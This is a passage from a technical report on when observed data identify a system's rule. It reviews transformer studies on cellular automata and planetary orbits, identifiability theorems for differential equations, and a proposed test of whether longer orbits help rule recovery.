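| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 10.0 |
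| Transformer, 2 layers | 100 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 100 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 0.2 |
| Diffusion model | 24.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, with previous neighbourhoods | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.2 |

Per-cell accuracy hides most of these failures. At level 3, the convolutional network got 96.3% of cells right but completed only 18.9% of rollouts. LifeGPT, an earlier transformer that Guo and Liu retrained for the comparison, got 99.8% of cells right and completed 64.2%. If errors were independent, the convolutional network would almost never complete a rollout, so its errors must be concentrated in some rollouts. This would be expected if the model has a few entries of the rule wrong, or if one wrong cell causes errors in later frames.

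### When the frames are enough and the model still fails

The frames at level 3 determine the answer, so every failure there is due to the model. Scores at levels 2 and 3 are close, so the models that did well were working out the rule from the frames rather than recalling it from training. The convolutional network stayed at about 21% even with five times as much training. Larger transformers were not reliably better, and the two largest never learned to use the frames in some training runs.

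Guo and Liu trace the problem to how the input presents the evidence. A situation is in one frame and its outcome is in the next, so a model has to learn to pair them before it can look anything up. When the researchers attached to each cell its 3 × 3 neighbourhood from the previous frame, which added no new information, the score at level 3 rose from 25.8% to 99.9% (last row of the table). The change added 704 parameters to a network of about 166,000.

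Rare situations can also cause errors even when the evidence is complete. Guo and Liu's convolutional network, which reads two adjacent frames together, completed 99.7% of rollouts. In every imperfect run, the network had failed to learn a detector for one of the two rarest situations, each of which makes up about 0.2% of cells.

The two-layer transformers in *Spatial Induction Heads* got at least 99.99% of cells right when they continued trajectories of unseen deterministic rules, on rows of 16 or 32 cells and on a 6 × 6 grid. The rule tables had 8, 27 or 32 entries. The score is per cell, so it isn't directly comparable with the rollout figures.

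A model can also have the right rule but fail to apply it over several steps. Burtsev's basic model correctly predicted 96% of cells in the next row, but only 80% when asked to skip one row and less than 75% when asked to skip two or three. When given the rule, the model was close to perfect for the next row and with one row skipped, but only about 75% accurate with two or three skipped. In *Beyond Memorization*, Rodkin, Orel, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across several architectures. The models inferred unseen rules well enough to predict the next step, but did much worse as the number of steps grew. A wrong long-range forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred the wrong rule.

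### Entries that show only in their consequences

So far, an entry has counted as seen when the frames include both a situation and its outcome. Sometimes the frames omit an outcome but include its effects. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested whether a transformer can infer the missing outcome from those effects.

One experiment used Rule 150, under which a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. The rule's table has eight entries, one for each three-cell pattern, and Gray hid one by ignoring the model's error wherever that pattern occurred. The model never received the correct output for the hidden pattern, but a wrong guess would lead to wrong predictions a step later, in places where errors did count.

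Suppose the hidden entry is the one for 111, and call its output u. In the five neighbouring cells 1 0 1 1 1, the second has the neighbourhood 101 and the third has 011, so both become 0. The fourth has 111, so it becomes u. One step later, the third cell has the neighbourhood 0 0 u. It becomes u, because the visible entries for 000 and 001 give 0 and 1, so its recorded state reveals the hidden output.

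Gray used an equation solver to check how much the data determined. The hidden outputs were never identifiable from one step but always identifiable from two, so watching for longer does settle the rule here. It cannot in the glider's case, because the glider never uses the missing entries, so they have no effect.

Whether the transformer found the answer depended on the training method. With another rule, which had 8 of its 32 patterns hidden, all ten runs succeeded when the model predicted four steps in a row, passing its probabilities from each step to the next. When it rounded each prediction to 0 or 1 before continuing, one run in ten succeeded. When it predicted only one step, none did, and its 63% accuracy on the hidden patterns was about the same as always guessing their most common output. Rule 150 was harder. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded in 50 passes through the data, but with 220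 passes the model recovered the hidden entry in 47 of 60 further runs on patterns that had failed at first.

Rule 150 also rules out the simple explanation that the learner fills blanks by copying the most similar cases. Changing any one cell of a pattern reverses the output, so every pattern that differs from the hidden one in a single cell has the opposite value. Copying from those patterns would always give the wrong value for the hidden entry.

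### When the record skips frames

The problem is harder if whole frames are missing. Elser (2021), in *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times*, recovered rules from only a starting row and the row t steps later. If t is 1, one can read the rule table directly from the two rows. If t is larger, one has to find the rule and the missing rows together, which Elser did with an iterative search for a combination that satisfies all the constraints.

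In the hardest example, each cell depended on six cells, so the table had 64 entries and there were about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible rules. The random starting row of 200 cells contained 63 of the 64 patterns, so a single step left two possible rules. With t = 2, the search found three rules that fit. With t = 3, all 20 runs returned the true rule. This is good evidence that only one rule fits, but not proof, because the search does not check every rule. The average number of iterations rose from about 88,000 to 28 million.

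Extra data never enlarges the set of consistent rules. The number rises from two to three here because the data for t = 2 are the first and third rows, without the second, and so do not include the data for t = 1.

Elser states that the answer is unique if the starting row and the hidden rows together contain every pattern. That condition is necessary, since nobody can recover a rule entry that the system never used, but it isn't sufficient. For example, the rules "keep every cell as it is" and "reverse every cell" agree at every even time step from every possible start, because two reversals cancel. Someone who records only even steps can never tell them apart, no matter how many starts they try or how long they watch, but a single frame from an odd step would distinguish them.

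### Moore's theorem

Edward Moore proved a general limit in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of states. At each step the experimenter supplies an input and sees an output. The output depends on the current state, and the next state depends on the current state and the input. In a "multiple experiment", the experimenter has several copies of the machine, all starting in the same state, and can try different inputs on each.

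The theorem states that for any machine S and any multiple experiment on S, there are other machines that would have given the same results in that experiment, although some further experiment would distinguish them from S.

For an experiment that lasts at most k steps, the proof constructs a machine that imitates S while counting its steps, then changes its outputs after step k. This machine needs more states than S, but still a finite number. Only an experiment that runs past step k can distinguish it from S.

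The theorem holds only if the number of states is unlimited. Moore also showed that an experiment of bounded length can identify the machine, up to the naming of its states, if the experimenter knows how many states there are, that every state is reachable from every other, and that no two are equivalent. Similarly, if a cellular automaton's rule is assumed to be an 18-entry table, a single step from a starting frame that contains all 18 cases is enough to identify it. Without that assumption, "Life for a thousand steps, then HighLife" fits any recording of Life shorter than a thousand steps.

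### Testing the longer-orbits conjecture

Longer orbits would probably often help AutomataGPT. Most of its rule tables that matched the second frame gave the wrong third frame, so a learner that had seen the true third frame could have rejected them.

The conjecture fails for orbits that freeze, repeat or stay nearly empty without revealing every entry in the rule table. It can also fail when the orbit reveals every entry, because a model may not learn to use the extra frames. Guo and Liu's results make that a serious possibility for a transformer that reads a grid cell by cell.

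A test would have to separate the effect of time from the effects of a longer input and of new starts. One could train versions of AutomataGPT on the same rules, each with ten recorded steps as input:

- ten copies of the same step,
- ten successive steps of one orbit, or
- ten single steps from ten different starts.

Ten grids with different random densities, like those used to train AutomataGPT, would show the whole table more than 99% of the time, by the same approximation as before, because the sparse grids cover the empty situations and the dense ones cover the crowded situations. An orbit starts from only one density, so the researchers could also train a version on ten starts that share a density to see how much of any advantage over an orbit comes from the variety in density.

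The score should be the rate of exact recovery, compared with the best rate possible given the unseen entries. If the conjecture is right, a ten-step orbit should give better recovery than ten copies of one step, and the improvement should come from orbits in which new situations appear. If recovery is still poor on tests where all 18 situations have appeared, the problem is in the model and longer orbits will not fix it.

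Some of the test orbits should be lone gliders. If the test rules are drawn evenly from the 256 that fit such an orbit, no method can identify the right one more than once in 256 attempts on average, however many frames it is given. The tables the model returns for those orbits would show which rules it tends to return when the observations fit all 256 equally well.

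## Differential equations recovered from a single trajectory

A differential equation gives a velocity at every point of a system's state space, the set of all states the system could be in. If the system has two variables, x and y, its state is a point in the plane, and the equation determines how fast and in which direction that point moves. One well-chosen step can show all 18 entries of a cellular automaton's table, but a single trajectory of a differential equation usually covers only a curve in the state space. The velocities at all other points have to be inferred from assumptions about the rule class.

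### Many equations for one circle

Take the rule

x′ = y, y′ = −x,

where a prime means the rate of change over time. It describes a weight on a frictionless spring, with x as its position and y as its velocity. From the point (1, 0), the state moves clockwise around the circle of radius 1 and returns every 2π time units.

Now compare this rival:

x′ = y − x(x² + y² − 1), y′ = −x − y(x² + y² − 1).

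On the unit circle, x² + y² = 1, so the added terms are zero and both rules give the same velocity. A recording of the circle fits both rules equally well, however long or precise it is.

The two rules differ away from the circle. Let r be the distance from the origin. The true rule keeps r constant, but the rival rule gives r′ = r(1 − r²), so the state moves towards the circle from either side. If both systems start at radius 2, the true one keeps circling at that radius, while the rival spirals inwards and reaches a radius of about 1.05 after one time unit.

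A second recording, started at radius 2, therefore rules out this rival. But multiplying both added terms by (x² + y² − 4) makes them vanish on both circles, so the new rival matches both recordings and differs only from other starts. From radius 1.5, for example, it spirals out to radius 2. A third recording at radius 1.5 rules it out, but another factor, (x² + y² − 2.25), produces a rival that fits all three. Adding a factor for each circle works for any number of circles, so no finite number of starts identifies the rule among all smooth rules.

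The lone glider is the discrete counterpart, but it leaves only eight table entries open, while the circle leaves open almost the whole plane.

### When one trajectory is enough

*When Is a System Discoverable from Data?* (Shumaylov, Zaika et al., 2025) studies when trajectories determine a system's rule uniquely. It calls a rule F in a class V discoverable from n trajectories if there are n trajectories that fit F but no other rule in V. The definition only requires that such trajectories exist, so a rule can be discoverable even though some recordings of it, such as one of the system at rest, reveal very little.

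If two rules F and G both fit a trajectory, their difference F − G is zero everywhere on it. And if some non-zero function H in V is zero on the trajectory, then F + H fits as well as F does. In the circle example, H is the pair of added terms. So the trajectory identifies F if and only if the zero function is the only function in V that vanishes on it. Such a trajectory is called a "set of uniqueness" for V. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) proved this equivalence in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* for any class that is closed under addition and subtraction.

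If V contains all continuous rules, a system is discoverable from a trajectory only if the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point of the state space. If the trajectory misses some small ball, adding a bump to the rule, an extra velocity that is largest at the centre of the ball and fades to zero at its edge, leaves the trajectory unchanged. If the trajectory enters every ball, H must be zero everywhere because it is continuous. George Birkhoff proved that a system has such a trajectory exactly when it is topologically transitive, which means that some states in any region, however small, eventually reach any other region. Shumaylov and colleagues conclude that a system is discoverable from one trajectory among continuous rules if and only if it is topologically transitive.

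Few systems meet this condition on their whole state space. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection and a well-known example of chaos, fails to meet it because its trajectories settle onto a butterfly-shaped attractor. They leave the rest of the space unvisited, so many bumps can be added there.

The Lorenz system does better among analytic rules, which are those that a power series describes around every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are all analytic. A bump is not, because an analytic function that is zero on a small ball is zero everywhere. A non-zero analytic function can still vanish on a curve in the plane or a surface in space, as x² + y² − 1 vanishes on the circle. But in d dimensions its zeros have a Hausdorff dimension of at most d − 1. (Hausdorff dimension extends the ordinary notion to ragged sets and need not be a whole number.)

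The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, by numerical estimate. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that the dimension is greater than 2 by combining two earlier theorems: an idealised version of the system has an attractor of dimension strictly above 2, and the real equations behave like the idealised version. Because the dimension is above 2, the only analytic function of three variables that vanishes on the whole attractor is the zero function. Some trajectories come arbitrarily close to every point of the attractor, so any one of them determines the Lorenz equations among all analytic rules.

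### Conserved quantities

A conserved quantity is a function of the state, such as energy, that keeps the same value along each trajectory. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that a system is never discoverable among analytic rules if it has an analytic conserved quantity that varies between states. If the quantity g has the value c on a trajectory, then g − c is zero there but not everywhere, so adding a multiple of it to the true rule gives a rival rule that produces the same trajectory. For several trajectories with values c₁, c₂ and so on, the product (g − c₁)(g − c₂)… replaces g − c. The rivals of the circle are constructed this way, with g = x² + y².

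Many of the systems in a first physics course fall under this theorem, including ideal springs, frictionless pendulums and planets orbiting a star.

A trajectory can also fail to identify its rule when nothing is conserved, provided some non-zero analytic function of the state starts at zero and cannot leave zero. In the rival system, the rate of change of x² + y² − 1 is −2(x² + y²)(x² + y² − 1), which is zero on the unit circle. A state that starts on the circle therefore stays there, and its trajectory does not identify the rival system. The researchers prove that identification fails only in this way. A trajectory fails to identify an analytic rule exactly when there is a non-zero analytic function whose rate of change near the starting point is at most a constant times its distance from its starting value.

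### Does discovery require chaos?

The paper's subtitle is "Discovery Requires Chaos", but one of its own examples is a counterexample. Add friction to the spring:

x′ = y − εx, y′ = −x − εy, with ε > 0.

(Shumaylov and colleagues use the mirror image.) The state spirals in toward the origin, so the system is not chaotic. Yet every straight line through the origin crosses the spiral infinitely often, at points that accumulate at the origin. An analytic function that is zero on the spiral is zero at all these points. Along each line it is an analytic function of one variable, and because its zeros accumulate, it must be zero on the whole line. This holds for every line through the origin, so the function is zero everywhere, and the spiral identifies the rule.

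The argument also applies to the rival rule in the circle example. Its trajectory from radius 2 spirals towards the unit circle, and the points where it crosses each line accumulate at radius 1, so this one trajectory is enough to identify the rival among all analytic rules. No finite number of trajectories is enough to identify the true rule. Neither system is chaotic, because a continuous-time system in the plane cannot be.

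The condition for continuous rules is also weaker than chaos. Suppose a point on the surface of a doughnut moves at one steady rate around the ring and at another through the hole. If the ratio of the rates is irrational, the point comes arbitrarily close to every part of the surface. Two nearby points never drift apart, however, so the motion is not chaotic.

Chaos is not sufficient either. A frictionless double pendulum moves chaotically but conserves energy, so it is not discoverable among analytic rules. The paper explains that such systems are chaotic only in parts of the state space. That is correct, but it means that "chaos" in the subtitle has a narrower sense than usual. The main text is more carefully worded and describes chaos as "not technically necessary in all function classes".

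The spiral's proof depends on perfect data. With ε = 0.1, each turn shrinks the radius to 53% of its previous value, so an instrument that can resolve 1% of the starting radius can record only about seven turns. With ε = 0.0001, the radius shrinks by 0.06% per turn, and a recording of a few turns looks like a circle. In theory the rule is discoverable for every positive ε but not at ε = 0. From a real recording, it gradually becomes harder to recover as ε approaches 0. A chaotic system has an advantage over the spiral because its motion through the attractor doesn't die out.

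### Noise and the Lorenz-96 experiment

Shumaylov and colleagues also prove a bound for noisy data. They model the rule as a weighted sum of p given functions, such as 1, x, y, x² and xy, and fit the weights by least squares. The fit uses the p × p Gram matrix, whose entries are the average products of each pair of functions along the trajectory. If some weighted sum of the functions vanishes on the attractor, the long-run version of this matrix has no inverse and least squares has no unique answer. The inverse exists if the attractor is a set of uniqueness.

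Suppose that noise shifts each measured state by at most δ and each measured velocity by at most δᵥ, and that the system mixes exponentially fast, so that its state soon has almost no statistical connection with where it started. If the noise is low enough and the observation time T is long enough, then with high probability the error in the recovered rule, averaged over the attractor, is at most

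aδᵥ + bδ + c/√T,

where a, b and c depend on the system and the chosen functions. The last term comes from the speed at which averages over the trajectory approach their long-run values, and halving it takes four times as long. Watching for longer does not reduce the other two terms.

The researchers tested the role of chaos on Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 40 variables arranged in a ring:

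uᵢ′ = (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ₋₂)uᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ + F.

The constant F is the strength of the forcing, and the system becomes chaotic at about F = 4.2. Rules made of polynomial terms up to the third degree were each fitted to a single trajectory, for 26 values of F between 3 and 8 and 30 trajectory lengths between 100 and 5,000 time units. Each rule was then tested on 300 states drawn from a box that extended beyond the trajectory by 30% of its range in each variable. A rule counted as discovered if the average relative error of its velocities was below 10%.

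The fitted rules generalised to the test states only above the onset of chaos, and only once the trajectory was long enough. The researchers fitted the required length as roughly 431 + 782/h, where h is the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, a measure of how quickly nearby trajectories separate. This gives about 1,200 time units for h = 1 and 2,000 for h = 0.5.

The experiment supports the link with chaos, but it doesn't test the theorem about attractors. For a system with 40 variables, the theorem requires an attractor of dimension above 38, and the researchers do not show that Lorenz-96 has one. The successful fits also came from a much smaller class, the cubic polynomials. The setup lists a warm-up of 5,000 time units. If the training data begin after it, they leave out the approach to regular motion, which is what identifies a damped spiral.

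The Hénon–Heiles system, which models a star moving in a galaxy, is a standard example of a chaotic system that conserves energy. The relative error of its recovered equations never fell below about 0.9, even with the longest trajectories. The energy minus its observed value is a cubic polynomial that equals zero along the trajectory, so adding multiples of it to the true equations gives different equations that fit the same data. The researchers' library included terms up to the fourth degree, so it contained this polynomial and its product with each variable. The true equations need no terms above the second degree, and a library limited to that degree would have excluded all of these alternatives.

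### Narrower rule classes

Limiting the degree also affects whether data from a circle identify the rule. Any nonzero polynomial that vanishes on the unit circle is a multiple of x² + y² − 1, so it has degree 2 or more. Among linear rules, there is therefore no rival. Among polynomial rules of degree up to 3, the first rival fits one circle, but a rival that fits two circles needs degree 4 or more, so recordings of two different circles identify the rule.

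| Rule class | Recordings of the circle system | One trajectory that fills the Lorenz attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One is enough | True rule is outside the class |
| Polynomials up to degree 3 | Two are enough | Enough |
| Analytic | No finite number is enough | Enough |
| Continuous | No finite number is enough | Not enough |

A linear rule for n variables has the form x′ = Ax, where A is an n × n table of numbers. One trajectory identifies A among linear rules unless it stays within an invariant subspace. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional counterpart, smaller than the whole space, and trajectories that start in it never leave. If the entries of A are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 almost every starting point lies outside all such subspaces. Researchers often summarise this as "almost all linear systems are identifiable from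 a single trajectory".

Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, show that the summary fails when many entries of A are exactly zero, as they are in networks where each variable influences only a few others. Consider three variables with

x₁′ = 0, x₂′ = 0, x₃′ = x₁.

If x₁ starts at 2 and x₂ at 1, both stay constant, and x₃ rises at a steady rate of 2. The rule x₃′ = 2x₂ gives the same trajectory. It has as many terms as the true rule, so a preference for sparse rules would not distinguish them. A second trajectory that starts with a different ratio of x₁ to x₂ would rule it out.

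Two variables that never change always cause this problem, and each corresponds to a row of zeros in A. If each entry is zero with probability p, independently of the others, a given row is all zeros with probability pⁿ. Casolo and colleagues use the chance of at least two such rows as a lower bound on the probability that no trajectory identifies A:

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹.

For ten variables, the bound is about 0.004% if on average half the entries are zero, 29% if 80% are zero, and 91% if 90% are zero.

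As n grows, the change becomes a sharp threshold at p = 1 − ln(n)/n, or about ln(n) non-zero entries per row. For 1,690 variables, that is 7.4 per row. Casolo and colleagues cite a reference network of 1,690 poplar genes with a sparsity of about 0.997, or roughly five interactions per gene. A network of 1,222 genes in the bacterium *E. coli* is even sparser. Real gene networks are neither linear nor random, so these comparisons only show that such sparsity is realistic.

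The researchers then tested two common methods on simulated systems with 3 to 50 variables. SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics) uses regression to select a few terms from a library, and a neural ODE represents the velocity with a neural network. They restricted both methods to linear equations and kept only the fits that reproduced the observed trajectory well. Even among these fits, the pattern of zero and non-zero coefficients was generally less accurate for sparser systems. SINDy did better on small systems whose coefficients were almost all zero, probably because it sets small coefficients to zero.

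### What a known conservation law adds

If conserved quantities cause the ambiguity, knowing them in advance might remove it. Suppose the learner knows that x² + y² is constant in the circle system. The velocity must then be at right angles to the line from the origin, which excludes every rival that spirals. But the rule

x′ = y(x² + y²), y′ = −x(x² + y²)

also conserves x² + y² and matches the true rule on the unit circle. At radius 2 it goes around four times as fast.

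To exclude such alternatives, Shumaylov and colleagues use a law that also sets the speed equal to the distance from the origin. At each point only two velocities satisfy both conditions, (y, −x) and (−y, x), and any piece of the trajectory is enough to tell which is right. This proves that prior knowledge can restore uniqueness, but the "conservation law" here already specifies the whole rule except the direction of rotation.

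Another version assumes only that x² + y² is constant, but allows only rules with a skew-symmetric Jacobian, a symmetry condition on how the velocity varies from place to place. In the plane, this leaves only rules of the form x′ = a + cy, y′ = b − cx. One circular trajectory determines the three constants, so the restriction is enough to identify the rule without any conservation law.

The general theorem is more useful than these examples suggest, because it lets the data determine the rule in the directions the trajectory explores and the known law determine it in the others. For an unfamiliar system, it is hard to know a law strong enough to determine the rule in those remaining directions.

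### One soliton, two equations

The same ambiguity affects partial differential equations, which describe how a whole profile changes, such as the height of water along a canal. The Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation for shallow water waves is

w_t = −6ww_x − w_xxx,

where w is the height, w_t its rate of change over time, w_x its slope along the canal, and w_xxx its third derivative along the canal. One solution is a soliton, a single hump that keeps its shape as it moves:

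w = (c/2) sech²((√c/2)(x − ct − a)).

Here a sets the starting position and c is the speed. The hump's height is c/2, so taller solitons move faster.

Any profile that moves at speed c without changing shape also satisfies the one-way wave equation w_t = −cw_x. A recording of one Korteweg–de Vries soliton therefore fits both this equation and the Korteweg–de Vries equation, as well as any weighted average of the two. Scholl and colleagues credit earlier work on equation discovery with noticing this example. They attribute the ambiguity to a linear relation between the equations' terms, since 6ww_x + w_xxx equals cw_x at every place and time on the soliton.

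Two solitons with different speeds refute the one-way wave equation, because it has only one c. They do not refute every rival. On a soliton, c = w_xx/w + 3w, and substituting this for c in the wave equation gives

w_t = −3ww_x − w_xw_xx/w,

which fits a lone soliton of any speed. This rule agrees with the KdV equation only on profiles where w_xx/w + 3w has the same value everywhere. That is true of a single soliton but not of two that overlap, so one would have to record a fast soliton overtaking a slow one. More recordings of lone solitons would not help.

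### How many trajectories are enough

An experimenter who can choose many initial conditions may be satisfied with an approximate rule. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (Pan and Bölcskei, 2026) gives bounds for this case. It measures the distance between two equations by comparing all their trajectories from a given region of initial conditions. Each trajectory of one equation is matched to the closest trajectory of the other, and the distance is the largest gap between matched trajectories.

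For linear rules, this gap is proportional to the difference between the matrices, up to constant factors. The guarantee is weaker for Lipschitz rules, which have a known limit L on how quickly the velocity can change from place to place. If two such rules differ slightly, the gap is only guaranteed to be at least on the order of the difference squared. Matching all trajectories to within 0.0001 therefore guarantees only that the velocities match to within about 0.01, times a constant.

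To learn a Lipschitz rule for d variables with error ε, it is enough to start trajectories on a grid with spacing proportional to ε² and measure them at time intervals also proportional to ε². This takes about ε^(−2d) trajectories. For two variables, that is roughly 10,000 trajectories for an error of 0.1 and 100 million for an error of 0.01, before constant factors. Far fewer may be enough, and Pan and Bölcskei's own simulations suggest that the squared bound is too pessimistic.

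This is compatible with the circle example. More than one rule still fits any finite number of circles, but the limit L restricts how much those rules can differ between the circles. If two rules agree on circles a distance h apart, their difference changes by at most 2L per unit of distance, so it is never more than Lh between neighbouring circles. Outside the region of the starting points, there may be no such guarantee. Pan and Bölcskei construct one-variable rules that agree on every trajectory that starts in the region but differ beyond it.

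Observing d trajectories with linearly independent starting points is always enough to identify a linear rule. Some linear rules need all d. Under x′ = x, for instance, every trajectory runs straight out from the origin and gives no information about the other directions. Pan and Bölcskei's bound has to cover such worst cases, so it is consistent with the result that one trajectory is enough for almost all linear rules.

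### What equation-finding methods report

Casolo and colleagues observe that researchers usually report how well a learned equation reconstructs the observed trajectory (functional accuracy, in this report's terms), but rarely whether it is the equation that produced the data (exact recovery). Both rules for the circle, for example, would have a reconstruction error of zero.

Methods that return a formula let researchers compare candidate rules directly. Shumaylov and colleagues point out that (x² + y²)xy is visibly different from xy, although the two are equal on the unit circle. A neural network returns no formula, so researchers can detect the ambiguity only by testing the network away from its training data.

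When several formulas fit the data, the one a method returns depends on how the method ranks them. *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) proves this for neural networks designed to produce readable equations. If the measurements are complete and noise-free, and the network can express a law that fits them, the method returns a fitting law with the smallest penalty. The penalty can be chosen to favour short formulas. Proving that the returned law is the true one requires a further identifiability condition. Favouring formulas with few terms gives the right answer for the circle, because the true rule is shorter than the alternatives above, but the wrong answer for a single soliton, because the one-way wave equation has one term and the true equation, KdV, has two.

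Tests on chaotic systems may not show whether a method can detect that several equations fit the same trajectory. According to Shumaylov and colleagues, most equation-discovery benchmarks use chaotic systems, where a long trajectory often determines the equation within the class being searched. A method that cannot detect multiple fits can still score well on exact recovery in these tests. The same method may return a wrong equation for a frictionless pendulum, with an equally small reconstruction error.

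The researchers hypothesize that this may also help explain why machine learning has done so well at forecasting the weather, which is chaotic, and less well in engineering, where designers avoid chaos. They acknowledge other causes, such as the amount of data available. Their theorems also assume that the observer records every variable, but no weather station records them all. Hidden variables create further ambiguities, which the section on neural circuits describes.

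A fairer benchmark would include systems that conserve energy and would test each learned equation from starting points with a different energy from the training data. In the circle example, that means training at radius 1 and testing at radius 2.

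## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

A single circular orbit does not determine the law of force, much as the circle in the previous section did not determine the differential equation. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1 and turns through one radian per unit of time. To stay on a circle of radius r at angular speed ω, it must accelerate towards the centre at ω²r, which here equals 1. An inverse-square pull of k/r² and a spring-like pull of kr both provide this acceleration if k = 1. Both laws therefore predict the same orbit, and observing this planet for longer cannot distinguish them.

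Adding a second planet at distance 4 distinguishes the two force laws within one orbit. The inverse-square pull there is 1/16, so 4ω² = 1/16 and ω = 1/8, and the second planet takes 8 times as long as the first to complete an orbit. The spring-like pull is 4, so ω = 1 and both planets take equally long. In general, if the pull is proportional to 1/rⁿ, a planet four times as far out takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ times as long.

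Two planets therefore determine n if the law is a power of the distance. If the pull can be any function of distance, two circular orbits give its value at only two distances. But most orbits are somewhat elongated, so each covers a range of distances, and a large collection covers all the distances in between. The theorem on conserved quantities still allows other analytic rules that produce the same orbits, but none of them is a pull towards the sun that depends only on distance. Millions of orbits are enough to determine the form of the law, so if a model trained on them returns a wrong one, the problem is probably in the learner.

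### Right positions, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. They wanted to know whether it would learn Newton's mechanics or only make accurate predictions, as Kepler did with his ellipses. Each system had one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's.

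The researchers recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU (astronomical units, the distance from the Earth to the sun) and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next bin.

The predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. Compared with a forecast in which the planet stays where it is, their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

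Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on the force vectors at 1% of the recorded positions in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other positions were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 systems, they trained it to predict the strength of the force, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions, with the two masses and the distance between them as inputs.

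Newton's law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of 1,000 predictions, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search found Newton's law all five times when the researchers applied it to an "oracle", a nearest-neighbour method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the five formulas are weak evidence for this. All the samples came from one fine-tuned model and one test set, so there was only one function to describe. If no short formula describes it, the search returns whichever formula happens to fit each sample best. Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Their values vary by less than a factor of two, because each is the cosine of a number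 between −1 and 1, while the true forces vary by many orders of magnitude. The search probably found no real pattern in the predictions.

The model also cannot be using these formulas to predict positions. Under a nearly constant pull (n = 0), a planet four times as far out would take about twice as long to complete an orbit, rather than the actual 8 times as long. A model with that error would not have an R² above 0.9999. None of the formulas reproduces the orbits, so none is a degenerate solution for them.

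### Whether positions reveal the force

In the main experiments, the recorded positions determine a planet's acceleration but not the force on it, so a wrong force would not be the model's error. The acceleration is F/m₁ = Gm₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's, so the planet's mass cancels out. Two planets on the same orbit therefore produce the same recorded positions even if their masses differ by a factor of 10,000, the full range of planet masses in the data.

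In a real system, the star's recoil would reveal the planet's mass. But a planet of 10⁻⁵ solar masses at 10 AU moves a star like the Sun by only about 0.0001 AU, far less than the width of each bin, which is about 0.014 AU.

Vafa and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. For the solar system, they scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest had magnitude 1. Both masses then cancel, leaving a vector that points towards the sun and has length (r_min/r)², where r is the planet's distance from the sun and r_min is the smallest value of r. The positions determine this vector completely, so unknown masses cannot explain the poor force vectors.

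In the larger experiment, the training data included two labelled points from every test orbit. If the force is F₁ at distance r₁, Newton's law gives F₁(r₁/r)² at any other distance r on that orbit, so the labels determine the answer in principle. But the input at test time did not include these labels. The model had to store a constant for each of 1,000 orbits during fine-tuning and retrieve it at test time, whereas the oracle received the masses directly. The model could therefore fail because it did not store or retrieve the constants correctly.

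The best answer to the objection comes from a new model that the researchers trained on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses. The bodies in each pair orbit their common centre of mass. The ratio of their distances from that centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the period and size of the orbit give the total mass. Both masses can therefore be inferred from the positions, at least roughly, although many recordings cover only a short arc because bodies this light move slowly. Symbolic regression on this model's predictions still returned an incorrect force law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

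Vafa and colleagues' negative result therefore still holds despite the question about masses, but it does not establish that the model failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. The model was not originally trained to predict forces. It could compute accelerations internally in a form that brief fine-tuning fails to recover, or it could predict positions without using accelerations.

### The inductive bias probe

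A single quantity such as force may be an unlucky choice of test, so Vafa and colleagues also built a more general one, the inductive bias probe. It tests whether a model generalises from a few examples according to a proposed state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. When the number of states is finite, it works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all inputs that lead to the same state share a label.
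2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled inputs.
3. Record the labels that this copy gives to new inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 datasets in all.
5. Compare the labels that the copies give to pairs of inputs.

The probe measures two inductive biases. R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same label. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is one minus the probability that two inputs in different states get the same label. Both are needed because a model that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB. Even an ideal learner gives two different states the same label half the time by chance, so the researchers rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

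In the "lattice" task, a walker starts at position 1 on a short line, and the model's input is a sequence of moves (left, right or stay). "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a model that tracks position should treat them alike. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Every model's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time, but this is a weak test because a model that predicted only "stay", which is always legal, would score the same.

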